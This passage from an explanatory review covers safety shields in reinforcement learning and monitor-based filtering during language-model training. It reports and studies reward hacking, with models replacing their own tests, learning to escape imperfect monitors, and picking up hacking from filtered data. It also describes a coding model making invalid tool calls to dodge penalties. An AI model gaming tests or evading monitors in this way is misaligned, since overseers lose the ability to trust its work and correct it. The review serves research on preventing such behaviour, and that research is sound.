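The teacher also learns which kind of rescue to use and when to change it, by trying different sequences on one student after another. In the game Frozen Lake, a student must cross slippery ice without falling into the water. A soft reset puts the student back one step, and a hard reset sends it back to the start. Students with only soft resets found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would be final without the teacher. Students with only hard resets never explored far enough to reach the goal. The best sequence began with soft resets, then switched to hard ones.

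In a second game, Lunar Lander, students had to land a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground. The teacher could keep them inside a narrow funnel above the pad or a wide one. These are averages over ten students per method:

| Training | Failures during training | Failure rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 17.6% |
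| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |

The staged curriculum prevented nearly all training crashes and produced students almost as reliable as those that had crashed more than a thousand times, but its students still failed about one landing in ten. The theorem guarantees safety only for students that have learned to stay within the teacher's limits, and it can't ensure that a particular student will learn to do so.

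#### Fading the shield out

Penalties don't work with action masking, because a masked agent never proposes a forbidden action. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, gradually switch off a shield of this kind and report that agents can learn to mimic it and keep the performance they gained from it. If the shield applies 90% of the time, then half the time, then never, the agent experiences the consequences of forbidden actions while it can still learn from them.

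Those consequences are real failures that the shield was meant to prevent. Carr and colleagues therefore recommend this approach for overly cautious shields, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

#### Minimizing human takeovers

When the shield is a person, the inequality F(π) ≤ F(π′) + p gives a reason to train for fewer takeovers. An episode in which the supervisor never steps in would have gone the same way without a supervisor. But takeovers also become rarer when the supervisor stops paying attention, so someone has to count both the takeovers and the failures that the supervisor missed.

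In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) try to discourage dangerous behavior before a takeover is necessary. A person labels dangerous states, and a group of neural networks learns to predict those labels. The agent then loses reward in proportion to the predicted probability of a catastrophe, and at a steeper rate once that probability passes a set level. The Atari agents in the previous section, by contrast, lost points only when a proposed action was blocked. Xu and colleagues also store safe and unsafe experience separately, to counter the forgetting that kept the Atari agents returning to danger.

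### Tests with the shield off

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports tests that directly tracked what the policy was learning by running 1,000 games without the shield every 10,000 training steps. Agents that had trained behind a shield with no feedback about unsafe actions scored lower and broke more safety rules than agents that had never had a shield. Adding that feedback greatly reduced the violations.

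Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found a similar pattern with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Their shield uses a *control barrier function*, h, which measures the remaining safety margin and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The shield requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

so the robot may approach an obstacle quickly from far away but must slow down as the margin shrinks. The penalty grows with how badly a proposal breaks this rule and how far it is from the shield's correction. Yang and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 random environments:

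| Training | Success, shield on | Success, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The first two methods look the same with the shield on but differ by 54 percentage points with it off. Nearly all of that difference comes from the penalty, which worked almost as well without any shield in training. The shield mainly added safety while the robot was learning. It also helped somewhat when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. In that case, without a shield at test time, the combined method succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone.

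The best agents still failed more often without the shield (about 7% of the time) than with it (1%). On a real humanoid robot, a policy trained with the combined method climbed steps 30 centimeters high with no shield running, while one trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled.

The same method did much worse with several robots. Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an arena while avoiding each other and obstacles. For robots with momentum, policies trained with a shield and this kind of penalty collided in 23% to 67% of episodes once the shield was off. With four obstacles, at most about 12% of the robots reached their goals. They explain that the penalty discourages approaching any obstacle, and every route through a crowded arena approaches one.

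They tried two changes to training instead of a penalty. The first was to learn only from actions that the shield had let through or substituted, without ever estimating the value of untested proposals. The second was *distillation*. They generated artificial states in which robots were close to a collision, calculated what the shield would do in each, and trained the policy to do the same. No robot had to be in danger for this. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, the results without a shield were:

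| Training | Episodes with a collision | Robots reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm (SAC) behind the shield | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% |

The first row shows the most extreme dependence in these experiments. Every robot completed its task, but almost every episode included a crash. Policies that combined both changes and sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. This is strong evidence, although a true rate of one collision in 600 episodes would still give the same result about 5% of the time. In 17 of 18 flights on real quadrotors, with no shield at any point, every drone reached its goal without contact.

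### No experience of recovery

If a shield has always kept an agent out of dangerous states, the agent may not know how to recover from them. This is particularly a concern for SAILR, because its training episodes end at the first override and the learner never sees how the backup recovers. The learner can explore a dangerous state only if the backup would do no better than the agent, in which case the shield doesn't intervene.

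Wagener and colleagues' guarantee limits how often the bare policy fails when it starts where it started in training and the world responds as it did then. A policy can meet that limit by staying away from danger, even if it can't recover from it. If someone pushes the robot or sets it down in an unfamiliar position, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a policy fails 3% of the time from its usual starting points but always fails from unfamiliar ones. If 5% of its starts are unfamiliar, its overall failure rate is 7.85%.

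Gadipudi and colleagues measured a gap of this kind by moving policies trained in teams of three into teams of sixteen. For the policy that had learned only from executed actions, collisions rose from 8% of episodes to 100%. Its training data contained no crowded near-collisions, because the shield had prevented them. With distillation added, the rate was 7%. A policy trained by distillation alone had a rate of 2%, though fewer of its robots reached their goals. For these robots, distillation from the shield largely made up for the missing experience.

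Their guarantee also states what that instruction has to cover. For robots that can change velocity instantly, the probability of a particular collision at any one step is at most

C × E[ν²] / (αρ)².

Here ν is the amount by which the policy breaks the shield's rule in the training states, E[ν²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the safety margin. C is an upper bound on how often the deployed robots visit any region of states, relative to the sample used for distillation. If they visit some region five times as often, C is at least 5. If they reach states that the sample left out, no finite C exists and the guarantee fails.

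Even with good coverage, the bound can be loose. If C is 5 and the rest of the expression is 0.001, the limit is 0.5% per step, or 50% over 100 steps. For robots with momentum, including the drones, Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests, because the error from acting in discrete time steps can take up most of the safety margin.

Developers with a good simulator can provide the missing experience more directly by letting the agent fail in simulation. In Lunar Lander, the students without a teacher each crashed more than 1,200 times during training, and they had the lowest failure rate when acting alone.

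## Does blocking bad outputs during language-model training remove the tendency?

Developers also use filters when training language models, usually to judge finished outputs. They can penalize an output that the filter flags, leave it out of the update, or fine-tune the model only on outputs that passed. All three methods avoid rewarding the bad output, but they have different effects on the tendency that produced it.

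### Penalize, screen or imitate

GRPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, compares each attempt at a task with the average of its group. The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores, so each attempt's training weight is

weight = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

A positive weight makes the model more likely to repeat an attempt, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem. One is a *hack* that passes the tests by exploiting a flaw in them, one is an honest solution, and two fail. The hack and the honest solution each score 1, and the two failures score 0.

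| Treatment of the hack | Hack | Honest solution | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Penalty: its score becomes 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Screening: it leaves the group | 0 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Fine-tuning on whatever passed the filter | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The last row shows plain imitation, which weights all remaining examples equally. This filter removes only hacks, so the failures stay in the data.

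With no filter, training reinforces the hack as strongly as the honest solution. The same happens if a shield silently repairs the hack and the repaired version earns the reward of 1, which is another case of action aliasing. If a penalty cancels the reward, training treats the hack the same as an honest failure. Screening treats the hack slightly better than an honest failure, because training discourages failures but does not update on the hack.

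On a problem that the model can't solve, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and without a filter the hack's weight rises to +1.73. If a penalty reduces the hack's score to 0, all four scores are equal and all four weights are zero, so training doesn't discourage the hack. To discourage it, the penalty has to be larger than the reward. With a score of −1, the hack's weight is −1.73.

### A model that replaces its own tests

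In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared penalties with screening on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They gave it medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each prompt named the function that would test the answer, but didn't point out that the model could replace this function by defining one with the same name in its answer. An answer counted as a hack if it failed the real tests and passed the model's own.

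Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. In every run without a filter, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. At the end of training, it hacked 79% of the time, and another 14% of the time it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. The researchers changed the function's name for these final evaluations, so the model hadn't just memorized the original name. They also ran the evaluations without a filter, so the figures measure the model's own behavior.

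They then used the real test results to flag every hack during training. The trained model hacked about 0% of the time with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, and 0.9% of the time with screening. Both versions also solved more problems than a model trained without any loophole, which surprised the researchers. A filter used in training can therefore affect a model's tendencies, which a shield around a finished model can't do. In this case, though, the filter prevented a tendency from forming rather than removing one, since the model had hardly any tendency to hack before this training.

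The 0.9% occurred even though screening had removed every hack from the updates, because the labels judged outcomes and flagged only answers that failed the real tests. An answer that solved the problem and also replaced the tests was not flagged, so it earned the full reward, and the model replaced tests more often as training went on, even though screening kept out the complete hacks.

It's unclear how well these results carry over to other models. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. They found Qwen 3 models were much slower than OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models to generalize a hacking habit from one problem to another. The tendency may be stronger in other models, so a filter that contains it in Qwen may not contain it in them.

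### When the filter makes mistakes

Outside an experiment, nobody has perfect labels. Suppose a monitor catches a share c of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts. Let R be the reward for passing the tests and P the penalty. On a problem the model can't solve, a hack earns R − cP on average and an honest failure earns −fP. Hacking stops paying only if

P > R / (c − f).

*Steering RL Training* set both R and P to 3. It simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time by flipping a tenth of the labels at random, so c was 0.9 and f was 0.1. The penalty would have had to exceed 3.75 at that accuracy, and 7.5 with labels that were 70% accurate.

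One of the three runs with a penalty and 90% accurate labels ended in heavy hacking, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%. *Steering RL Training* traces the failure to a few hacks that the monitor missed early in the run, which earned the full reward. By step 100, about a fifth of the model's outputs were hacks. Most of them were penalized, but the average reward for a hack was still higher than the reward for an honest attempt that failed.

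Training can reinforce hacking only after the model produces a hack that earns reward. At the starting rate of 0.09%, with 256 outputs per step, the model would attempt a hack about once every four steps. Whether one of those attempts gets past the monitor early on is largely luck. This fits the results, in which most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%.

#### Real monitors

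The researchers also tried two monitors that had no access to the real test results. One was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of the three runs that used it for penalties ended in hacking, while one of the three that used it for screening did. The other monitor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks but also flagged many answers that weren't hacks. Using it for penalties still protected against hacking, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking.

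Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. These numbers are small, but they point in the same direction as the weights in the first table. At equal monitor accuracy, however, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized ones. A mistaken penalty pushes the model away from good code, while mistaken screening only removes a usable example. If the screen discards too much, the hacks it misses make up a larger share of what remains. In one run, the screen was removing more than half of all outputs when hacking became dominant.

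Two conference papers followed in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* added a medical task and reported that the best methods matched training without a loophole, but warned about imperfect monitors and differences between runs. The fuller paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten runs per setup instead of three and trained for twice as long on the programming task. Its results were less encouraging, as most runs still ended in hacking when the penalties came from an ordinary probe or a language-model judge.

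The probe's earlier success probably depended on its training data. In 2025 the researchers trained it on examples of hacking from the same kind of programming task, while the ordinary probe in the 2026 paper was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the programming task itself, it suppressed hacking again. This approach works for a developer who already knows what the hack looks like.

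A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Training can exploit a real monitor's tendency to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, but random errors have no pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues conclude that training against even a highly accurate monitor can teach a model to escape detection.

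#### Where monitors did reduce the behavior

The same paper also reports clear successes. In its medical task, the model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for going along with a patient's mistaken suggestion. A first attempt at penalizing answers flagged by a probe made no difference. The researchers then lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, replaced the hardest questions with easier ones, and used the probe to screen answers instead of penalizing them. Agreement with mistaken patients was 22.4 percentage points lower than after training without a monitor, and accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Penalties from a more capable judge, combined with the same changes to the threshold and questions, reduced agreement by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

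In a second task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The improved judge reduced fabrication by 86.2 points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9, because it detected about 30% of the fabrications that appeared during the model's training, compared with 68% in the probe's own training data.

According to an earlier abstract of the paper, for the ICML conference, the improved monitors cut hacking from between 70% and 100% to zero. According to the November version, *some* of them cut it to its level before training. The difference matters for the medical task, because the model already gave in to some mistaken patients before training. The monitor kept training from making this tendency worse but did not remove what was already there.

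Penalties half the size of the reward did not reduce hacking, as the inequality implies, because even with a perfect monitor a hack would still earn more than an honest failure. When the penalty grew with the monitor's score, up to twice the reward, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

Hacking also depended on problem difficulty. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Hacking was most successful where the model had no honest way to score. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend easier problems, and they don't consider monitoring a substitute for fixing the tests.

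### A commercial case of screening gone wrong

The programming tool Cursor trains its model, Composer, on its users' sessions. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and at first the developers discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

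The first table suggests how this can happen even though a discarded example has no weight of its own. On a hard task, most of the remaining examples are failures, and training makes each of them less likely. Some of the probability they lose shifts to the broken calls, which are excluded from training. The developers solved the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for an edit it hadn't written. The share of sessions with edits began to fall steeply. A clarifying question is often the right response, so no filter for bad outputs would have flagged the habit. Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop in edits through their monitoring and changed the reward.

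A shield's blocks could have the same effect as Composer's broken calls. If a developer drops every blocked command from the next round of training, a blocked command lowers the model's score less than an honest attempt that fails.

### Fine-tuning on outputs that passed

Imitation avoids some of these difficulties because it contains no reward to exploit. In the simplest account, it should also reduce the tendency. Suppose a model does something unsafe with probability p, a filter catches a share c of those cases, and a new model learns to reproduce what is left. Its rate should be

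p′ = (1 − c)p / (1 − cp).

For model A from the section on hiding, with p = 2% and c = 95%, that gives about 0.1%, a twentyfold improvement. With a perfect filter, the result is zero.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a case in which a model hacked more after training with the best filter they could make. They used programming problems with several test cases each, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special exception for it, and they counted any such exception as a hack.

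They produced and used the data in three steps:

1. They had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the wrong ones. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They removed the hacks. For each problem they generated ten answers and looked for a clean one, then filtered the result again with a language-model judge and inspected it by hand.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the clean answers without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

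The resulting model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the hacking rate fell, as the formula predicts. The answers were equally clean in both cases, so the difference came from deleting the instruction.

The answers also included the model's written reasoning, which the filter did not check. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one of them as wrong. In one passage, the model considered adding a condition to get around an incorrect test, then decided to write the correct function first. The model wrote these thoughts because the prompt told it to pass the tests. Training on the same text without that instruction teaches the model to think about passing tests without being asked, which sometimes leads to a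 hack later.

#### Objections in the comments

Readers of the post raised several objections, some of which the authors answered. One reader suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that the dataset had only 146 examples and that a manual check had found two or three missed hacks, which were then removed. Azarbal added that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

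Another reader wondered whether most of the reasoning was as suspicious as the published excerpts. In a random sample of ten, Azarbal classed two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent. So the effect came from a dataset whose reasoning mostly looked harmless, and someone who skimmed it would probably have approved it.

A third objection was that the filter distorts the data. If it removes the problems that invite hacking, the remaining reasoning about hacking comes from problems where a model could do little more than talk about it. Generating ten answers per problem partly addresses this objection, because a tempting problem stays in the data if even one of its ten answers is clean. The reader also predicted that removing every passage with a stated intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect on other models. The authors agreed that training on the answers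 alone would be a valuable test, but they had not run it.

Responding to the claim that the training and test problems came from the same distribution, one commenter pointed out that the training data contained no hacks, while nobody filtered the model's answers at test time. This is accurate, and the same difference arises in any shielded system when someone later switches off the shield.

The trained model also hacked nearly as much as one given ordinary training on hacks alone. A commenter called this comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests by any means, so that model had learned to hack when told to. The objection is fair, and the comparison with the original model is more informative.

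The effect also depended on how much a model hacked beforehand. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini's clean answers to train other OpenAI models. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot. In each case, it was still higher than after training with the instruction left in. The clean answers seem to lower the rate while the reasoning raises it, so the same data can reduce hacking in a model that hacks often and increase it in one that hacks less. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But their result refutes the general claim that a model can't learn a habit from data in which the habit never succeeds.

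### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the reasoning as well might not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model, which never receives the instruction, is fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student sometimes names cats when asked for its favorite animal.

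A filter that looks for mentions of cats can't stop this transfer, because the data contains none. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, likewise say that standard auditing would miss the signal, but they found a possible way to detect it. When they gave the teacher its trait by steering its internal activity, training a student on the teacher's data produced updates that correlated with the steering direction.

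According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, though later work found transfer between different models when the teacher's tasks covered many subjects. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model they tested, they found it for only four animals. Hadley and Gultepe report transfer in Gemma and Llama models, while Nief and colleagues found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

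Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The trait transferred most strongly when the added set was medium-sized, more weakly when it was very small or very large, and not at all when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the *system prompt*, the fixed text at the start of every conversation. In one experiment, the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without one.

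If this account is right, a developer who retrains all of a model's weights faces less risk. But OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the strong results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the same cause. The traits in these experiments were also harmless preferences that researchers had added with an instruction. A tendency to overstep permissions might transfer more or less easily.

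Subliminal learning may account for part of the result with perfect labels, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had produced the data. But subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because training on the data also made other models hack more than ordinary training did.

### Reusing a shielded system's logs

When a shielded system's logs become training data for the next model, what that model learns about a blocked proposal depends on how the developer prepares the record. The following effects are inferences from the training rules and the experiments above:

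| What the developer does with a blocked proposal | Likely effect on the next model |
|---|---|
| Leaves it in as text to imitate | Learns to make the unsafe proposal |
| Drops the whole session | Learns less about the situations where the old model went wrong |
| Cuts the proposal but keeps the reasoning before it | May learn the line of thought that led to it |
| Puts a safe action in its place | Learns the safe action, perhaps after reasoning that doesn't fit it |
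| Keeps it as context but trains only on what followed | Learns how to act after a refusal, with little change to its first attempt |
| Counts it as a negative example | Becomes less likely to propose it, if the shield was right |

The experiment with perfect labels suggests particular caution about deleting text from the prompt. A shielded agent may have acted under instructions that the next model won't receive, such as a warning that a web page looks hostile or a request to find a safer path after a refusal. Training the next model without those instructions can teach it to behave well without them, which is often why they are deleted. It can also teach the model to reason about how to get an action approved. Keeping the original prompt avoids this problem, but the new model may then behave well only when that prompt is present.

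The conditions for subliminal learning also fit this case fairly well. A company's next model often shares a base model with its current one. A product tends to use a similar system prompt in every session, and its users ask about all kinds of subjects. Evidence from Nief and colleagues suggests that full retraining would make transfer less likely. The developer could also train a model from a different family on the logs, at least for comparison.

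Even if the new model learns only what the records literally contain, the shield's errors affect the result. Model A made 200 unsafe proposals in 10,000 tasks, and the shield blocked 190 of them. If the developer drops those 190 sessions, ten unsafe proposals remain among 9,810 sessions. A model that imitated these records perfectly would make unsafe proposals on about 0.1% of its tasks, down from 2%. If the shield had missed the ten at random, it would also catch 95% of the new model's unsafe proposals, and harm would fall to about one task in 20,000.

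But suppose that all ten were of a kind the shield never recognizes. The new model's remaining unsafe proposals would then all be of that kind, and the shield would miss every one. The shielded system would still do harm on 0.1% of its tasks, while overrides fell from 190 to zero. Someone who read only the log would conclude that the tendency was gone. A test with the shield switched off would reveal the remaining tendency only if something other than the old shield judged the results.

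## Is changing the weights better than correcting the output?

One clear advantage of retraining a model over correcting its outputs is that the effect remains when the correction isn't running. But the effect may be narrower than it looks. In several experiments, retrained models passed ordinary tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the data they had learned the misbehavior from. The two methods also overlap, because both can aim at the same behavior.

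### One target, two ways to reach it

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without it, the best policy would be to repeat the highest-scoring answer every time. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best balance of reward and penalty is the policy

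π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π₀ is the original model, x the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

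Suppose a model answers some prompt unsafely 20% of the time. Unsafe answers have a reward of −2, safe answers have a reward of 0, and β is 1. The unsafe answers then have a total weight of 0.2 × e⁻², or about 0.027, and the safe ones have a total weight of 0.8. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives an unsafe rate of 0.027 / 0.827, or about 3.3%.

A shield can produce the same rate without training. Suppose it passes every safe answer and 13.5% of unsafe ones (e⁻² is about 0.135), and the model generates a new answer whenever one is blocked. The outputs then follow exactly the same distribution, and each takes 1.2 attempts on average. Korbak and colleagues class this kind of filtering as the simplest *decoding-time* method, which changes how a system draws answers from a model without changing the model. They treat training and decoding as two ways to approximate one target, and choosing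 that target as a separate decision, so a badly chosen reward undermines both methods.

The two systems stop being equivalent once something changes:

| Change | Original model with the shield | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the runtime part | Unsafe 20% of the time | Still unsafe 3.3% of the time |
| Fine-tuning raises the original model's unsafe rate to 50% | About 11.9%, if the shield still misses 13.5% | Depends on how much of the earlier training survives |
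| Users send unfamiliar prompts | Depends on whether the shield recognizes unsafe answers there | Depends on how the training generalizes |

The last row matters because the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Training adjusts a single set of weights using a limited sample of prompts, and the formula doesn't guarantee the right behavior on others. A runtime correction is computed separately for each prompt, but it relies on its own estimate of what is unsafe. Karnik and Bansal, for example, took their definition of unsafe text from a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. That classifier could easily miss dangerous medical advice in a polite answer.

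### Guiding a model while it writes

*Guided decoding* corrects an answer while the model is writing it. Language models write one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The method needs an estimate V of the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the text so far. A common version multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength of the correction.

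This only approximates the target above. In the example, the exact multiplier would be V + (1 − V)e⁻². A token that leaves the answer with a 50% chance of being safe (V = 0.5) should therefore keep 57% of the weight of a token that guarantees safety. With λ = 2, the common version gives it only 37%, so it penalizes uncertain tokens more than the target requires.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replace the multiplier with a threshold. Their method removes every token whose V is below c and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If the original model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe answers that the method disrupts is at most

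c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p.

For p = 0.8, that is 2.8% with a threshold of 0.1 and 25% with a threshold of 0.5. The proof assumes V is exact. Developers have only an estimate of V, so Einbinder and colleagues also give a procedure for setting the threshold from a separate collection of safe answers.

If the estimates of V can be wrong by up to 0.1 and λ is 10, errors can shift as much as 46% of the probability from some tokens to others under the exponential version. The threshold version changes only if an error pushes a token across the threshold, so it is more robust than the exponential version when most tokens are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but can be less robust when many are borderline.

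*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares guidance with retraining, but on task success, not safety. The system starts several attempts at a task, scores each partial attempt with a separate value model, drops weak attempts and continues from copies of promising ones. With an exact value model and enough attempts, the results approach the target distribution. On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher with 25 guided attempts than after GRPO training, though the GRPO scores came from an earlier paper.

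The gain disappears when the guidance is removed. On an online shopping benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 0.543 with guidance and 15 attempts, and 0.171 with a single unguided attempt. Most of the difference came from the number of attempts, since picking the best of 15 unguided ones scored 0.519. The method also needs an environment that can run attempts in parallel and discard most of them. A simulated shop allows this, but an agent working on a live database can't undo a deletion when another attempt turns out better.

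### Steering during use and steering during training

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, allow a closer comparison because developers can use the same vector at run time or during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that starts from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery, and collects the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activity in the two cases.

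An operator can suppress the trait at run time by subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activity. In *preventative steering*, a runtime intervention designed to be temporary, the developer adds v while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach it the trait, then stops adding it after training. Because v already supplies the trait, the weights can fit the data without moving as far in that direction.

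*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests both run-time and preventative steering for flattery and hallucination, with the same vectors at the same layer of the network. But run-time steering acts on the original model, while preventative steering acts during fine-tuning on the trait. The paper also measures general knowledge and compliance with harmful requests only for preventative steering. Its design can reveal side effects of preventative steering, but not which method would better repair a model that already has the trait.

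Other experiments have measured the side effects of run-time steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed accuracy on two knowledge tests by less than 5%, but made *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, more successful. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found larger losses in accuracy. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be concise or diplomatic left its accuracy within 5 to 10 points of normal, while steering it toward emotional or creative behavior reduced accuracy severely. A developer would have to check both ability and safety for each trait.

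#### Repairing a model that has already gone wrong

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced this effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Two ways of steering the model toward honesty removed only about half of that increase, lowering the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. The same steering more than restored the model's honesty, raising its score on a separate test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, compared with the original model's 56.3%.

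*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested both steering and a round of fine-tuning on harmless answers in a small Gemma model. The fine-tuning reduced misalignment more than steering did, though a substantial amount remained.

Some methods combine the two approaches. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* trains small add-on networks whose strength an operator can adjust while the model runs. In one setup, they improved safety on a test of harmful requests by 93% and kept 98% of the model's score on a conversation benchmark. The loss of general performance was 8 percentage points smaller than with ordinary safety fine-tuning. But the safety training is in the add-on, so detaching it exposes the original model. *VSPO* (2026) instead uses steering to vary a model's attempts during GRPO training,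 so that the change becomes part of the weights.

### Steering against a penalty in the update

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave small language models programming problems and permission to rewrite the tests. They used pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of which involved programming, to find a direction in the models' internal activity that closely tracked reward hacking.

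They then used this direction in two ways. *Steering* removed it from the model's activity while the model was generating its training attempts. *Advantage modification* left the attempts alone but reduced the reward for those that scored high along the direction, either by subtracting a penalty or by multiplying the reward by a smaller factor. For comparison, they also tried penalties from another language model acting as a judge. After training, they measured how often each model hacked when it could, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't:

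| Training | Hacks, Phi-4-mini | Hacks, Llama-3.2-3B | Solved, Phi-4-mini | Solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Steering | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang argue that steering did poorly because it acted only while the model was writing, so training could adjust the weights to get around it. That may be right, but it can't fully explain the result, because the subtracted penalty was also part of the training update and did only slightly better than steering.

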